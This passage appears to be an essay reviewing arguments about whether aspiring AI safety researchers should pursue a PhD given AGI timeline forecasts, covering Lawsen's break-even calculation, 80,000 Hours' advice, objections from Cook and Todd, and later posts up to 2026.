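Lawsen took his numbers from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In March 2023 its users' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, was July 2027. Lawsen said it would be a mistake for someone starting a six-year PhD to conclude that AGI would arrive two years before they graduated, because a median is only the date by which forecasters see a 50% chance. The same forecasters gave AGI a 7% chance of arriving in 2027, a 41% chance of arriving after January 2029, about six years away, and an 11% chance of not arriving before 2050. They also saw a 9% chance that AGI, under the question's definition, already existed.

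There was a 91% chance that AGI hadn't arrived yet and a 41% chance that it still wouldn't have arrived in six years. If work done after AGI arrives is worthless, a career that starts six years late keeps 41/91 of its value, or about 45%. To break even, the PhD has to make the person's later work about 2.2 times as valuable (91/41).

Lawsen didn't want readers to take this figure literally. He thought nobody could forecast AGI reliably, and that work done afterwards was very unlikely to be worthless. He also thought a PhD was closer to an entry-level research job than to more school, at least once any classes were over. Collin Burns, for example, was in the second year of a PhD when he published a paper that Lawsen admired. If students do useful research during the PhD, they lose less than six years of work, and the gain needed to break even is smaller than 2.2.

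But the calculation also gives the graduate a full career's value even if AGI arrives soon after graduation. If AGI came in eight years, someone who went straight to work would have eight years to contribute and the graduate only two. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 2.2.

Lawsen's other argument doesn't depend on forecasts. Some careers require or nearly require a PhD, so a person who skips the degree ends up in a different career rather than in the same job six years earlier. Either career could be much better than the other.

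He made several concessions to people who expect AGI soon. If AGI is near, it will probably grow out of something like today's best systems, which are harder to study at a university than at a company. Students also can't be sure of getting a topic relevant to safety. He also thought that starting a PhD before checking whether you could go straight into a career looked like a mistake, since many careers don't need one, and this advice applies however soon AGI arrives.

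### How 80,000 Hours used the argument

80,000 Hours published a new review of technical safety research in July 2023. It adopted Lawsen's conclusion and used his title as a heading, with brackets around "much". The review said that choosing a path that fits well probably increases a person's impact by more than a delay reduces it. It added that a student with a good mentor, environment and topic could do work at least as good as what they would do in a job at that stage, and could drop out fairly easily if they learned that there was less time than they had thought.

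The review links to Lawsen's post but leaves out the calculation and his warning about access to the best systems. Without the calculation, readers can't tell how much better a PhD has to be to justify the wait. A large spread in impact between jobs is a reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't in itself favour a PhD over a job.

80,000 Hours also argued that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive reduces the expected harm from a delay, but this is true only for some forecasts. The Metaculus median was just over four years away, so greater uncertainty would move some of the probability to after a six-year PhD. For someone whose best guess is 2038, most of the probability already falls after the PhD, and greater uncertainty would move some of it into the years of study. Lawsen had noticed this problem, and wrote that a flatter forecast might also make very early dates more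 likely.

### Objections from Cook and Todd

Tristan Cook, commenting on Lawsen's post, agreed that personal fit mattered and that people shouldn't plan around a median, but didn't think it followed that timelines hardly mattered. Since most timeline estimates had become shorter, Cook thought it very plausible that fewer people in the effective altruism community should be doing PhDs, and that people should need a better personal fit to start one. Cook also worried that the post would push slightly more people into PhDs. Lawsen replied that he doubted the ideal number of people doing PhDs had changed much, and that in any case the community shouldn't decide centrally how many people should follow each path, though he admitted he hadn't argued for this second claim.

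Cook's objection doesn't need central planning, because it follows from Lawsen's own method. The gain a PhD has to produce is one divided by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by graduation:

| Chance that AGI arrives during the PhD | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

For someone at the top of the table, differences in fit could easily outweigh the delay, while someone at the bottom would need an extraordinary PhD to make up for it. Lawsen's title is reasonable advice for people who think AGI is unlikely within six years, but poor advice for people who are nearly sure it will arrive by then.

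Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours objected that Lawsen had valued every year of work before AGI equally. Todd thought the AI safety community was probably growing by at least 40% a year and, if the danger arrived soon, would still be growing by 10% to 20% or more a year at that point. Doing a year of community-building work one year earlier would therefore make it 10% to 20% more valuable. He concluded that an extra year of work now was worth 3 to 10 times as much as one ten years later.

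The top of that range is too high for the growth rates he gave. Compounded over ten years, 10% a year gives a factor of 2.6 and 20% gives 6.2. A factor of 10 needs about 26% a year, which is consistent with his "or more", but he gave no support for a rate that high. His point still holds. Over six years, the same rates give factors of about 1.8 and 3, which would raise Lawsen's break-even gain from 2.2 to between 4 and 6.6.

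Todd gave two more reasons for urgency. Some research has to happen in order, so 100 people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten. And if the community can do more good in worlds where AI comes soon, it should prepare for those worlds more than their probability alone suggests. Someone who thought short, medium and long timelines equally likely might want 70% of people to plan for the short ones. Todd agreed that shortening one's median timeline from 25 years to 20 would hardly affect the decision, but he thought the important number was the probability of AGI within ten years.

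Lawsen answered that he had also left out considerations on the other side. He said that people working just before AGI will know much better what it looks like, and that senior researchers may become more useful as the field fills with juniors who need direction. He also thought Todd's example suited community building better than PhDs, because a PhD replaces a person's most junior years of work rather than postponing the whole career. This is a good reply if people learn as much in a PhD as in a job, but nobody in the exchange tried to show that they do. Todd accepted that work might become more valuable closer to AGI.

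They also discussed changing course. Leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, which favours starting. But Lawsen pointed out that people who learn that timelines are short only when AGI arrives can't act on the news, while people who learn that they have more time than expected can still change their plans. That favours acting as if time is short. He wasn't sure which consideration was stronger.

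Another commenter, jacquesthibs, had decided against a PhD a few years earlier, largely because industry paid more, and had become an independent researcher. This path made it harder to learn to do rigorous research and publish papers, and the lack of credibility might hinder some plans, but jacquesthibs still thought the freedom to learn only skills useful for alignment was worth it.

### Leike's advice in 2023

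In August 2023 Jan Leike gave much blunter advice in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He was now head of alignment at OpenAI and co-led its Superalignment project, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had committed to the problem 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Leike said nobody knew how much time there would be. He called the four-year deadline ambitious but said the team thought it could meet it.

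Leike called machine learning PhDs the traditional way into the field, especially for aspiring researchers, but said "I don't think you need that at all." He doubted that people considering one would have much time, and told them to "just go work on the problem now." In 2018, as Wiblin and Harris reported, he had recommended the degree because the field most lacked people with that training. A student who began a five-year PhD in autumn 2023 would graduate about a year after his new team's deadline. Leike was also recruiting researchers and engineers for the project, so he had a reason to want people immediately.

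On 12 August 2023, Tyler Johnston quoted this passage in a comment on Todd's forum copy of the 2021 review, which described a PhD as usually the first step. Johnston suggested that 80,000 Hours say more about other options and about what people give up by starting a PhD when AI might come soon. The July review, already on the website, covered both subjects, but its conclusion about timelines was nearly the opposite of Leike's.

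### Later arguments for and against

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, gave a clearer answer about timelines than 80,000 Hours had. The post mostly presents the views of Adam Gleave, who favoured PhDs for most people who want to lead research but thought timelines could decide the matter. He thought learning to lead research typically takes around five years. That makes the goal unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much more attractive to someone who expects it in ten, who would still have about five years to use the skill.

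Gleave's main reason was mentoring. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often see immediately whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week and hears what is wrong with it gets far more practice than one who waits for each project to finish. Gleave thought engineers at AI companies rarely got this practice because managers often set the research agenda. He still recommended a job on a great engineering team to people who mainly wanted to run experiments.

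A reader objected that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes give students an incentive to commit fraud. Gleave agreed that some labs do this, but thought even a mediocre PhD teaches basic habits, such as comparing results with a baseline and repeating an experiment with different random starting points. He had seen people with flawed supervisors become good researchers, though he admitted that universities may have selected people who would have done well anyway.

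*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was written by someone who had quit a German PhD in technical AI safety. Their experience was the opposite of what Gleave describes: projects that ran for months before anyone gave positive feedback, perhaps one meeting a week with a supervisor who might not know the topic, and papers that nobody used. People at a company hear about safety problems as they arise and can put their solutions into practice, while academics often have to guess which problems matter.

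The post also says that academics can test ideas on smaller models, and can do some kinds of work, such as building benchmarks, fairly cheaply. But the author regularly dropped ideas for experiments because they seemed to need more computing power than was available. This supports Lawsen's concession about access, though it is one person's experience.

The author still saw good reasons to do a PhD, such as learning to judge ideas or being unable to get a safety job. Another was that a PhD student interested in safety may take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in it, while a safety organisation would probably have hired another safety researcher instead. A commenter went further and advised anyone who wants to do research to take a PhD place if they can get one, because it is the easiest way for people without a doctorate to get research funding.

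Bilal Chughtai published *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* on 29 November 2024, roughly two weeks before many of the deadlines. The post addressed people who had just finished a short AI safety training programme and had no firm plans. Applications took between a few days and a few weeks, and usually cost about $80 each. Successful applicants would start around September 2025 and could use the months before then to look for something better. 80,000 Hours had made the same argument about the long wait in *Why you should consider applying for grad school* (2017), after advisers found that people they coached were too reluctant to apply.

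Chughtai argued for applying to PhDs, which takes only weeks, so his case is easier to accept than a case for doing the degree. He took no strong position on whether people with other good offers should choose a PhD. He thought strong engineers might be more useful helping with research, but weakly recommended that they apply too. One software engineer at a large technology company, who had assumed that PhDs took too long and offered too little computing power, decided to apply after reading the post and its comments.

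Chughtai, 80,000 Hours and the author who quit all think students should be willing to leave, but Batty warned in 2017 that people who drop out lose most of the value of a PhD. Both views can be right, because someone who leaves after two years keeps the skills and papers but has spent that time without earning the degree. The missing degree matters little for someone who wants to join an AI company that doesn't care about credentials, but a lot for someone who wants to be a professor.

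### Where the advice stood in late 2026

The dispute had spread well beyond effective altruism by 2026. Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports on a talk that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, gave at Stanford in June. He thought AGI might arrive within three years, and warned young researchers not to assume that the path from PhD to postdoc to permanent academic post was the safe choice. He said a single prompt to a new model might soon outdo two years of someone's work. He advised them to pick problems that get easier to solve as AI improves, and named AI safety as one field worth entering.

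Phillip Isola's *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026) encouraged students who were just starting. Isola told those worried about a five-year plan in a fast-changing world that a PhD student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, and that the student can move if the frontier does. Isola also noted that developments may take ten times as long as people expect. Isola's reply is a good answer to the fear that a topic will go out of date, but it doesn't help much with Leike's worry that safety researchers might finish their training after the most important decisions.

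80,000 Hours still had its 2023 advice on timelines online in August 2026, including the statement that transformative AI might plausibly arrive "by the end of the 2030s". In September it still listed the review among its AI-focused career paths in *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*.

The organisation had published a more urgent forecast elsewhere on its website in March 2025, when Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who sees only the review will probably imagine having more time. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his 2025 forecasts and found that he had underestimated the rate of progress. AI experts had too, and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated it by a wider margin. Leaders of AI companies had been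 only slightly too optimistic.

Faster progress than expected should raise the probability that people give to AGI arriving in the next ten years, the number Todd had called important in 2023, though it doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a student who started a PhD in autumn 2027 would still be in the first year. 80,000 Hours tells students they can leave if they learn there is less time than they thought, but the review doesn't suggest how short their timelines should be before they leave or decide not to start.
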